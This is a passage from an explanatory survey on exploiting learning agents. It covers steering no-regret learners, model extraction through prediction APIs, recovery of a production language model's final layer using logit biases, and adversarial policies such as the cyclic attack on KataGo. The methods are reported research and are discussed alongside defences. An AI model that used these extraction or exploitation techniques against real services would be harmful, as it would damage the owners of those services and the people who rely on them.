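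This success took a lot of practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, one training method used batches of 4,096 series with 100 updates each, so the targets took about 410,000 learning steps for each revision of the observer's method. In the Coin Game, each batch had 512 games of 16 episodes, with 16 moves per episode, or about 131,000 moves in total. Lu and colleagues do not give the total number of batches. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) adds that the original M-FOS averaged over many parallel games at each step, which gave it information that a single game might not contain.

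A rival company would not let an observer restart its agent thousands of times. If the observer knew how the company had trained the agent, it could train copies and practise on those, but the results would carry over to the real agent only if the copies learned in a similar way. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) nevertheless includes M-FOS among its case studies, because the method can steer other agents over long periods without access to their learning rules.

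### Steering a no-regret learner

An observer can sometimes avoid this practice if the target's learning rule has a known guarantee. A learner's regret is how much more the best single action would have earned over the whole game than the learner did. A no-regret learner keeps its average regret per round close to zero in long games. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, favours actions with higher total payoffs so far.

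*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an observer who knows both players' payoffs can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the target's actions is redundant in a certain technical sense. The Stackelberg value is the most the observer could earn by publicly committing to a mixed strategy and letting the target choose its best reply. The observer plays this mixed strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly the best. Every other reply then gives the target a payoff that is lower by a fixed amount, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses other replies must shrink towards zero.

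The observer can sometimes earn more if the target is mean-based, which means that it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Multiplicative weights is mean-based. The following game is adapted from one in the study, with the observer's payoff first in each cell:

| Observer's move | Target plays Left | Target plays Middle | Target plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
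| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the observer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the target chooses Middle and the observer loses 2. If the observer plays Bottom half the time or less, neither Left nor Right gives it a positive average payoff.

Suppose instead that the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the target always plays the action that would have earned the highest total so far. The observer plays Top for 500 rounds. The target settles on Left, whose total reaches 50, while Middle falls to −500 and Right stays at 0. The observer then plays Bottom for the remaining 500 rounds. After 50 of them, Left's total is back to 0 and the target switches to Right. Middle would now earn the target 1 point a round, but its total doesn't get back to 0 until the game ends. The observer earns 2 points in each of the last 450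 rounds, or about 0.9 a round over the whole game.

The target ends the game with no regret, because it has earned about 0 and no single action would have earned more over the whole game. But it would have gained 450 points if it had played Middle each time it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner avoids this kind of loss by checking each of its actions separately against the alternatives. Deng and colleagues prove that an observer cannot average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that has only two actions or plays a zero-sum game.

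Mean-based learners are also easy to predict. An observer who knows the target's payoffs can use its own past moves to calculate the running totals and forecast most of the target's choices without seeing the target's code. The guarantee does not carry over directly to several targets. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the observer earns less than the Stackelberg value.

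### When the observer must learn the target's payoffs

An observer who doesn't know the target's payoffs can try different mixed strategies and see how the target replies. A mean-based learner responds slowly, because each new test has to outweigh the totals from earlier play. If each test has to last as long as all the play before it, the length of the game doubles with each test, and 20 tests take more than 500,000 rounds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game with M actions in which an observer needs a number of rounds at least exponential in M to learn the Stackelberg strategy against certain mean-based learners. Against no-swap-regret learners, a polynomial number is enough. An observer can therefore need much longer to learn the payoffs of mean-based learners, even though they are easier to exploit.

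*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that no method lets an observer learn to steer every no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome. It also gives methods that work when the observer can assume more about the learner's algorithm.

A strategic target might also conceal its payoffs. Suppose a guard is trying to learn from break-ins which of two warehouses a thief values more. A thief who prefers warehouse A could break into B for a month, wait for the guard to move there, and then rob A. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan et al., 2024) concludes that when both players are rational, the uninformed player cannot always overcome its disadvantage through repeated play alone. Earlier studies found that the uninformed player could always catch up, but the paper concludes that this was only because at least one player in them was not fully rational.

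### Known rules and intractable plans

An observer who knows the target's learning rule completely may still be unable to find the best plan. The observer can easily simulate the target's response to any one sequence of moves, but with ten possible moves there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 rounds. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that no efficient method can always find a nearly optimal plan against multiplicative weights unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They show that any such method could also solve a hard version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short route through many cities.

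*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. In the paper's games, any efficient planner sometimes falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round, even if it can randomise and is designed for that particular learner. These games are worst cases, and the number of actions grows with the length of the game. In the game with three replies above, a simple plan earned about 0.9 per round.

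The difficulty disappears in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an observer who plays the best reply to the learner's current policy in every round does nearly as well as one who follows the best possible plan, with a gap in total payoff no larger than the learner's regret bound. Planning ahead therefore adds little, though knowing the learner's next policy can still raise the observer's payoff in a short game. Over 100 updates of matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 a round from a naive learner by anticipating the learner's next policy.

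### Two players who predict each other

The targets discussed so far learn without trying to predict the observer. If both players predict each other, each player's predictions can change the behaviour that the other is trying to predict.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which two players can both learn to predict the play of a repeated game. Each player knows its own payoffs, has a prior over the other's strategies for the whole game, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected payoff. If each prior gives some positive weight w to the strategy that the other actually uses, both players eventually forecast the course of play accurately. This follows from the ln(1/w) limit on a Bayesian observer's excess loss. Each player then chooses a best reply to an accurate forecast, so play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. The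 players may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that neither makes.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that players who choose best replies may find it hard to satisfy the condition on priors. In one of his examples, two people play matching pennies, and each believes the other will play always heads, always tails or a fair coin flip every round. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, can play optimally by copying player 2's first move for the rest of the game. Player 2 can play optimally by doing the opposite of player 1's first move. Neither of these strategies is among the three that the other player considers possible.

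Suppose player 1 opens with heads and player 2 with tails. From the second round on, both play tails and player 1 wins every time. Player 2 has seen heads once and then only tails, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the coin flip. Player 2 therefore keeps expecting heads half the time and sees no reason to change, however long it keeps losing.

Adding more strategies to the list does not solve the problem. Nachbar considers lists that treat the players and their actions alike and include simple variations of each strategy. In matching pennies and many other games, if both players can learn to predict every strategy on such lists, at least one of them has no best reply on these lists. For any predictable strategy player 1 might choose, player 2's list contains one that defeats it. If player 1 could learn to predict the winning strategy, player 1 would stop using the losing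 one. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to players who randomise and settle for nearly optimal replies.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the players need to learn only optimal play. This makes rational learning of an equilibrium possible in an important class of games, including coordination games, where players benefit from making matching choices.

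Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumption about priors. They start with a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise among all their actions. They add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once before play begins and known only to the player who receives it. Both players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves. If the random amounts are small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, even approximately, and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium.

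The reason is easiest to see when the players care only about the current round. If player 1 is certain to play tails and player 2 predicts this, player 2 will play heads. If player 1 predicts that, player 1 will switch to heads. Both forecasts can therefore be right only if someone randomises, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when two actions have equal expected payoffs. Suppose that player 2 gains 1.03 for winning with heads and 1 for winning with tails, and loses 1 otherwise. Player 2 is indifferent only if the forecast probability of heads from player 1 is exactly 203/403. In any round there are finitely many possible histories, and so finitely many possible forecasts, but the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, so the chance that a forecast ever equals the required value is zero. Foster and Young need a much longer proof for players who also care about the future.

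The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality, so it doesn't apply to a program that randomises whenever two actions are nearly equal in value. It also concerns only the players' forecasts of each other, not those of an onlooker whose predictions affect neither player. If two players of matching pennies both use fictitious play, each comes to expect the other to play heads about half the time, but an onlooker who knows the rule and their starting beliefs can calculate almost every move they will make.

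## Prediction services copied through their queries

A company that sells predictions usually leaves its model unchanged between updates, and its customers choose the inputs. A customer who wants to copy the model can therefore study a fixed policy and query it about rare situations without waiting for them to arise. Research on model extraction began with simple spam and fraud filters and moved on to the services that cloud companies sell.

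### Finding a boundary from labels

A simple spam filter adds up the features of an email, each multiplied by a weight, and labels the email spam if

w·x + β > 0.

Here x lists the email's d features, w lists their weights and β is a constant. The filter's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the sum is zero. It is a straight line if there are two features and a plane if there are three.

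Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) how to recover such a filter from its labels alone. The observer starts with one input that the filter labels spam and one that it doesn't, tests the point halfway between them, and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Twenty halvings narrow the search to about a millionth of the original distance. The observer repeats the search in each dimension to collect enough points on the boundary to calculate where it lies.

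An observer who sees only the labels can't tell how confident the filter is, because doubling w and β doubles every sum but leaves the boundary, and therefore every label, unchanged.

### One equation per query

By 2016 many services gave away this confidence as well. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned it with their predictions. A common model on these services was logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability:

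p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β))).

Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The left side is the log-odds, which the observer can calculate from the answer. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and β), so d + 1 independent queries determine them all.

For example, take a loan model with two inputs:

- For the input (0, 0) the service returns 0.119. The log-odds are −2, so β = −2.
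- For (1, 0) it returns 0.269. The log-odds are −1, so the first weight is 1.
- For (0, 1) it returns 0.731. The log-odds are 1, so the second weight is 3.

The observer can now calculate that the service would return 0.881 for (1, 1), and can do the same for any other input. If the service had returned only labels, the same three queries would have produced "no", "no" and "yes".

Tramèr and colleagues trained their own models to stand in for a company's, then copied them through queries. Copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, a copy cost less than 10 cents. The observer needs only enough queries to solve for the model's unknown parameters, so the price doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training.

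Neural networks and decision trees took more work to copy. A neural network's equations have no direct solution, so the researchers trained a copy to fit the service's answers. A decision tree gives no useful equations because it sorts inputs by a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds a threshold. But each end point of the tree usually had its own confidence score, so the observer could tell where an input had ended up. The observer could then change one feature at a time and find each threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and returned a prediction from the point where the input could go no further, so an observer could map the tree from the top down.

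| Target | What the service returned | Queries | Agreement on tested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Probabilities | 41 on average, 113 at most | 100% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | Probabilities | 260 on average, 650 at most | 100% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | Probabilities | 5,410 on average, 11,125 at most | Over 99.9% |
| Decision trees | Confidence scores, with incomplete inputs allowed | 1,150 to 29,609 | At least 99.6% |
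| Logistic regression, two classes | Labels only | 827 on average | Over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | Labels only | 26,000 on average | Over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | Labels only | 108,200 on average | 99.2% on test data, 98.2% on random inputs |

The methods also worked over the internet. Copying a digit recogniser from Amazon's service took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents.

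### Rounding and withholding probabilities

A service can defend itself by rounding the probabilities it returns. Rounding 0.269 to 0.27 changes the log-odds in the loan example by only about 0.005, so the observer's weights would still be nearly right. Rounding loses more information near 0 and 1. For example, 0.996 and 0.999 both round to 1.00, although their log-odds differ by 1.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to copies of multiclass logistic regressions. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but still much better than copies made from labels. Some decision trees were better protected, because rounding gave several end points the same score.

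Withholding probabilities altogether has a larger effect. Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on the two-class models, 50 times as many as solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues needed fewer queries, reaching 99% agreement with 827. They trained a copy on the answers so far, queried the inputs about which the copy was least certain, and trained it again. For such small models, withholding probabilities raises the observer's bill from cents to perhaps a few dollars, and honest customers lose the confidence scores.

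### Why a good copy may be a poor predictor

Larger networks have too many weights for this kind of equation solving, so observers usually train a copy on the target's answers. An observer who wants to predict one particular target needs a copy with fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answers as the target even when those answers are wrong. A rival that wants to sell the same service needs the copy to be accurate instead.

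If a target mislabels 50 of 1,000 pictures, a copy that labels all 1,000 correctly is more accurate than the target and agrees with it 95% of the time, but predicts none of its mistakes. When the target screens uploads for banned images, those 50 pictures may be the only ones that matter to someone trying to get past it.

Accuracy can easily be mistaken for fidelity. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, a second network agreed with a target image classifier mostly because both were good at the task. The target had 193 million parameters, and its developers had trained it on a billion Instagram pictures. The second network, trained without any queries to the target on 1.3 million public pictures with their ordinary labels, agreed with it 95.1% of the time on a measure that counts each network's top five labels. When the researchers trained on the target's labels for the same pictures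 instead, agreement rose only to 96.2%.

Queries do help when the observer has few labels. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photographs using MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures. With 250 queries, their copy agreed with the target on 96.4% of test pictures, while a copy trained the ordinary way with 4,000 queries agreed on 94.7%.

However, training can only bring a copy so close to its target. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, a copy had the same training data, starting weights and order of examples as the target. It still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of ordinary test pictures, because tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic made the two networks diverge. On pictures altered to fool the target, agreement was 73.6%. An observer who needs to predict rare mistakes has to recover the network's function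 more directly than by training a copy.

### Reading weights from the creases

Direct recovery is possible for networks built from ReLU units, which block negative signals. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, where one unit switches on or off.

In an example network, one unit contributes 3·max(0, 2x + y − 4) to the output. When the observer's queries cross this unit's crease, the line 2x + y = 4, the slope of the output changes by 6 in the x direction and 3 in the y direction. The observer can infer from these changes that the unit's weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, and can work out the constant from the position of the crease. The observer doesn't need the actual size of the weights, because the next layer can compensate for any change of scale.

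The observer can't tell from the crease which side the unit is active on. The functions max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend in the same way, because they differ only by z, which has no bend. The observer needs further tests to determine the sign. Once the observer knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and use the same approach on the next layer.

Jagielski and colleagues used this approach on networks with one hidden layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) made it far more precise and extended it to deeper networks. The first number in each row below is the number of inputs, the last is the number of outputs, and those between are the hidden layer sizes.

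| Layer sizes | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 |

Recovering the largest network, a digit recogniser, took less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003 on any allowed input, so the copy could predict the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

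Queries per parameter ranged from 24 to about 330, compared with 1 to 4 for the equation-solving methods in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing. Price alone would not stop an observer, since 3 million queries at Google's 2016 minimum price would cost about $1,500. A rate limit of 1,000 queries a day could, because copying the digit recogniser would then take eight years. However, an observer with 100 accounts could finish in a month, and the limit would not protect a logistic regression that an observer can copy with 41 queries.

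Carlini and colleagues assumed that the observer knew the network's layer sizes, could submit any input and received the full output, calculated with 64-bit precision. Rounding the output is probably a much better defence here than for logistic regression, because the observer has to measure small changes in slope.

Some networks are hard to recover even under these conditions. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a two-layer network of width 3k can output zero on all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of its inputs, where p is the number of values each feature can take. For pictures with 256 levels of brightness, a network of width 12 could output something other than zero on only one input in 4.3 billion. Like an automaton with a combination lock, such a network is easy to predict on almost all inputs, but finding the exceptions can take an exhaustive search.

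### Exact recovery from labels in 2026

A service can respond to these methods by returning only the label. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits and hides small changes in slope. But the decision boundary between two labels also consists of flat pieces, and it can bend where a unit switches on or off. An observer can find the boundary by binary search between two inputs with different labels, follow it to a bend, and measure the angle of the two pieces that meet there.

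Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) describe earlier versions of the method in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The first version, from 2024, took exponential time to find the signs of the units. A 2025 version took polynomial time, but its developers tested the sign step on trained networks only by looking at the internals.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), questioned whether the 2025 method really runs in polynomial time. They point out that a unit that is almost always active hardly ever produces a bend. A single such unit can block the whole recovery, and observing it switch becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They propose working out the unit's contribution from bends that units in the next layer produce.

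In 2026 Ito and colleagues recovered trained networks from labels alone. Their main advance was a new way to find each unit's sign. Earlier researchers had followed the boundary in both directions from each bend to see on which side they reached another change sooner, and needed 100 to 1,000 bends per unit. Ito and colleagues instead compared the angles of the boundary on the two sides of each bend. An active unit adds its weights to the boundary's direction, so the angle varies more from bend to bend on the active side.

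The comparison needs no new queries, because the observer has already measured the bends. In a test with exact measurements and 50 bends per unit, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right, while the walking method got 337.

Ito and colleagues copied only small networks from start to finish. These networks classified digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies agreed with the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, so the result does not directly measure how often the copies would agree with the targets on the pictures a customer would submit.

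Other researchers have relaxed some of the remaining limits. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the recovery by several orders of magnitude, mainly by grouping bends that belong to the same unit more quickly. It also extends the method to LeNet-5, a small image network. As its title indicates, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses targets whose layer sizes the observer does not know.

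Larger tasks are still difficult. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild two networks that classify small colour photographs into ten classes. The copies agreed with their targets on only 56% and 58% of pictures, even though parts of the procedure used the targets' internals, which an outsider could not see. Jagielski and colleagues had reached 94% on the same kind of pictures with 4,000 queries by training a copy of a different network, without trying to recover its weights.

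An observer who only wants predictions may not need the right weights. On their smallest networks, Biswas and colleagues found that agreement stayed high even when they withheld the target's weights from the sign search and more of the signs were wrong.

### The last layer of a language model

Commercial language models are far too large for any of these methods to recover in full. At 30 queries per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would take 3 trillion queries, even if the method worked on such a network. But the way these models produce their output exposes one layer.

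A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose a token, it first reduces everything it has read to a list of H numbers, called the hidden vector h. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W to get a raw score, or logit, for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wh.

V is usually tens of thousands or more, and H is much smaller, so the model can produce only a small fraction of the possible lists of V scores. If H were 1 and W were (2, 1, −1), every output would be a multiple of (2, 1, −1), whatever the prompt. If H were 2, all the outputs would lie on a plane. An observer who collects the scores for more than H varied prompts can find H by counting the independent directions among them.

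The same data reveal W, except for a choice of coordinates. For any invertible H × H matrix A, replacing W with WA and h with A⁻¹h leaves the outputs unchanged, because (WA)(A⁻¹h) = Wh. An observer therefore cannot tell from the outputs which version the developer uses.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues applied this idea to commercial systems. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final matrix, up to that choice of coordinates, from OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, which had hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000.

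The services returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens instead of all V scores, but they let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the score of any token. A large enough bias brings any token into the top few, and the observer can then subtract the bias to get the original score.

The earlier layers, which determine the hidden vector a prompt produces, all remained unknown. Someone who knows W knows the model's width and the range of outputs it could give, but can't predict its reply to a new prompt. To get a working copy, an observer has to train another model on the replies.

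OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack. One defence the researchers proposed was to refuse requests that both use a logit bias and ask for probabilities. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because the observer can still see which token scores highest.

A model that must answer A or B might give A a probability of 0.8, which is log-odds of about 1.39. The observer sees only the answer. If the observer adds a bias of −1 to A, the model still answers A, but with a bias of −2 it answers B, so the log-odds are between 1 and 2. A bias of −1.5 also produces B, which narrows the log-odds to between 1 and 1.5 and the probability to between 0.73 and 0.82. Each further query halves the remaining range of log-odds.

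Some language-model services still offered logit biases in 2026. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure how good a model's hidden probabilities are. The method makes one biased query per question, which shows whether the probability is above a randomly chosen threshold. For the average Brier score, hiding the probabilities adds at most 1/(3N) to the variance of the estimate, where N is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, that is an extra standard error of at most 0.018. An outsider can thus check whether a model is overconfident without learning its probability on any question.

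### Declining to answer near the boundary

A service can also refuse to answer some queries. A bank's fraud filter, for instance, might send doubtful transactions to a human reviewer. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares refusing queries at random with refusing those closest to the decision boundary.

Abstaining near the boundary is a good defence against a fraudster who already knows where the boundary is and wants to get a transaction just inside it accepted. In simulations on two datasets, such an attacker never succeeded if the service abstained near the boundary, but always succeeded within 50 tries if it abstained at random on 30% of queries.

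An observer who doesn't know the boundary, however, learns from each refusal that it is close. Suppose that a filter accepts transactions with a risk score below 0.62 and abstains within 0.01 of that threshold. The observer searches by halving:

1. The filter accepts a score of 0.5, so the threshold is between 0.5 and 1.
2. It rejects 0.75, so the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.75.
3. It abstains at 0.625, so the threshold is between 0.615 and 0.635.

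An observer who submitted random scores would need about 100 of them to locate the threshold this closely.

Gaikwad generalises the search to boundaries with many dimensions. Let d be the classifier's VC dimension, which measures how flexible its boundary can be. For a linear classifier, d is one more than the number of input features. Let ε be the share of ordinary inputs on which the copy may disagree with the target. The observer picks d lines that each cross the boundary and runs the halving search on each. Each line needs about log₂(1/ε) queries, so the total is of order d log(1/ε). Under random abstention, Gaikwad's worst case is of order d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a linear classifier with 384 input features and ε = 0.01, the totals are roughly 2,700 and 38,500 queries respectively, leaving out constants.

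If the observer can choose any input, the comparison makes random abstention look better than it is. Each ordinary label halves the remaining search range, and the refusal only ends the search early. In the fraud example, labels alone would have needed six queries instead of three to reach the same precision. If the service abstains at random on 30% of queries, the observer can repeat each unanswered query and finish with about 1.4 times as many queries as without abstention.

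Gaikwad acknowledges this for a single feature and argues that the gap remains for harder boundaries. But the proof of the faster rate assumes lines on which the label changes only once, and a search using labels also works on such lines. The d/ε figure is more convincing for an observer who must take inputs from ordinary traffic, such as one who can submit only genuine transactions. Gaikwad also notes that the two rates match for linear classifiers when the inputs follow certain common distributions, including the normal.

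A service can limit what an observer learns from refusals by abstaining over a wider band. If the filter abstained within 0.1 of its threshold, the observer could use a refusal to locate the threshold only to within 0.1. The observer could locate it more precisely by searching for the edge of the band, but only if the edge is sharp and the observer knows the band's exact width. The wider band also sends more of the honest customers to the human reviewer.

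In Gaikwad's extraction experiments, the service returned a label and the nearest input that would have received the other label. Some companies provide such inputs as explanations. With these explanations, observers needed 5 to 200 times fewer queries to reach 98% agreement with the service on seven tasks than with labels on random inputs. After 1,000 queries on census income data, disagreement was 0.1% with explanations and 2.4% without them. The experiments did not test abstention.

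Such an explanation reveals even more than these figures show. The targets were logistic regressions, which have flat boundaries, and the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. A single explanation therefore gives both a point on the boundary and the boundary's orientation, which is enough to predict every label the service will return.

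## Superhuman Go programs beaten by trained opponents

An observer who only wants to beat a target can train an opponent against it by trial and error, keeping whatever wins, without copying the target or even predicting its moves. Researchers call the result an adversarial policy, which is trained to beat one particular target rather than to play the game well.

### Winning by lying on the ground

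In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried this on simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play, in which a program learns by playing against versions of itself. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.

The researchers could see what the runner did but not its weights, and its policy never changed. For the blocker, a fixed runner is just another part of the environment, like gravity. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from situation s to s′ when the blocker does a and the runner does b. If the runner chooses b with fixed probabilities π(b | s), the blocker faces

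P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the runner's actions. This depends only on the situation and the blocker's own action, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find a good reply without ever estimating π.

Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the targets had received. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The blocker trained this way won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

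To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the trained blocker 99% of the time. Against a normal blocker, blinding the runner raised the blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%. The trained blocker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so an unusual sight alone did not cause the runner's losses. Training must have found postures that were especially confusing. Activity in the runner's network was also slightly further from normal against the trained blocker than against a random one.

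The method worked less well when the attacker had less freedom. In a sumo game, where a robot that falls over loses, attackers won 62% and 45% of games against two of the three humanoid targets, which was lower than the win rates of normal opponents. They also did poorly against four-legged robots, which observe fewer details of an opponent's posture.

### What the attackers could see of KataGo

Those robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Go programs are far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program when the research began, uses a neural network to give a probability for each possible next move and estimate who will win, then looks ahead through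 possible continuations. Look-ahead is counted in visits, and KataGo is superhuman from roughly 100 visits per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against KataGo with what they call gray-box access. They did not use its weights, but they could submit any board position to its network and read the outputs, including the probability of every move. When their attacker looked ahead, it sampled KataGo's replies from those probabilities. It thus used KataGo's own network as its opponent model, both in training and during matches. The attacker trained against weaker versions from KataGo's published training history before facing the strongest one.

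An observer who sees only the moves has none of these advantages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the observer could train a network to imitate the target. They expect this to take more than the tens of millions of time steps that other researchers needed to imitate simpler control policies.

Even with this access, the attacker's forecasts were imperfect because they left out KataGo's look-ahead. The attacker lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, five of them after reaching a winning position. When the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's look-ahead, it found the right move in all five positions, although one required 100,000 simulated visits for each KataGo move. With better forecasts, the attacker might have won up to five more of the 50 games.

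### The ring

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost every game.

They trained a second attacker against this patched version. It found a different weakness, known as the cyclic attack:

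1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks as good as dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, often over more than 100 moves.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring before KataGo defends it.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before its ring of stones is captured, although a person who has played for a few months might see how to save the ring.

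The second attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. Against the ordinary version, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had learned from. Its training still used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, because games against a target that looks far ahead take a lot of computation.

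The attacker beat KataGo despite being a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about the level of a novice.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network has trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal play. Wang and colleagues supported this with a test in which they broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, although the real state of the game was almost the same.

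More look-ahead only partly makes up for the misjudgement. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning one. But the attacker learned to set deeper traps for opponents that look further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### From an open program to a closed one

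The attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had never trained against either, and it still predicted their moves as if it were playing KataGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, did much better after learning the strategy from records of the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had placed the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo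 resigned at move 210.

In these games Pelrine saw only the target's moves. The gray-box access and the million practice games were needed to find the weakness but not to use it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one. Human players have since done this with the cyclic attack, which works against the closed programs FineArt and Golaxy. Keeping their weights secret did not protect them, because an open program, probably built in a similar way, had the same flaw.

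Earlier evidence that weaknesses carry over between programs came from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), which found that inputs altered to disrupt one Atari-playing program also disrupted others trained on the same game.

However, not every weakness carries over from one program to another. The attacker that exploited passing won almost every game against the KataGo network it had trained on, but by the end of its training it won only about 22% of games against an earlier KataGo network. An observer who finds a flaw in an open program can't be sure that a closed program shares it without playing against that program.

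### Retraining and other defences

An obvious defence is to train the target against the attack. Gleave and colleagues had tried this with the runner, and the original attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new attacker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had, by tripping the runner instead of confusing it.

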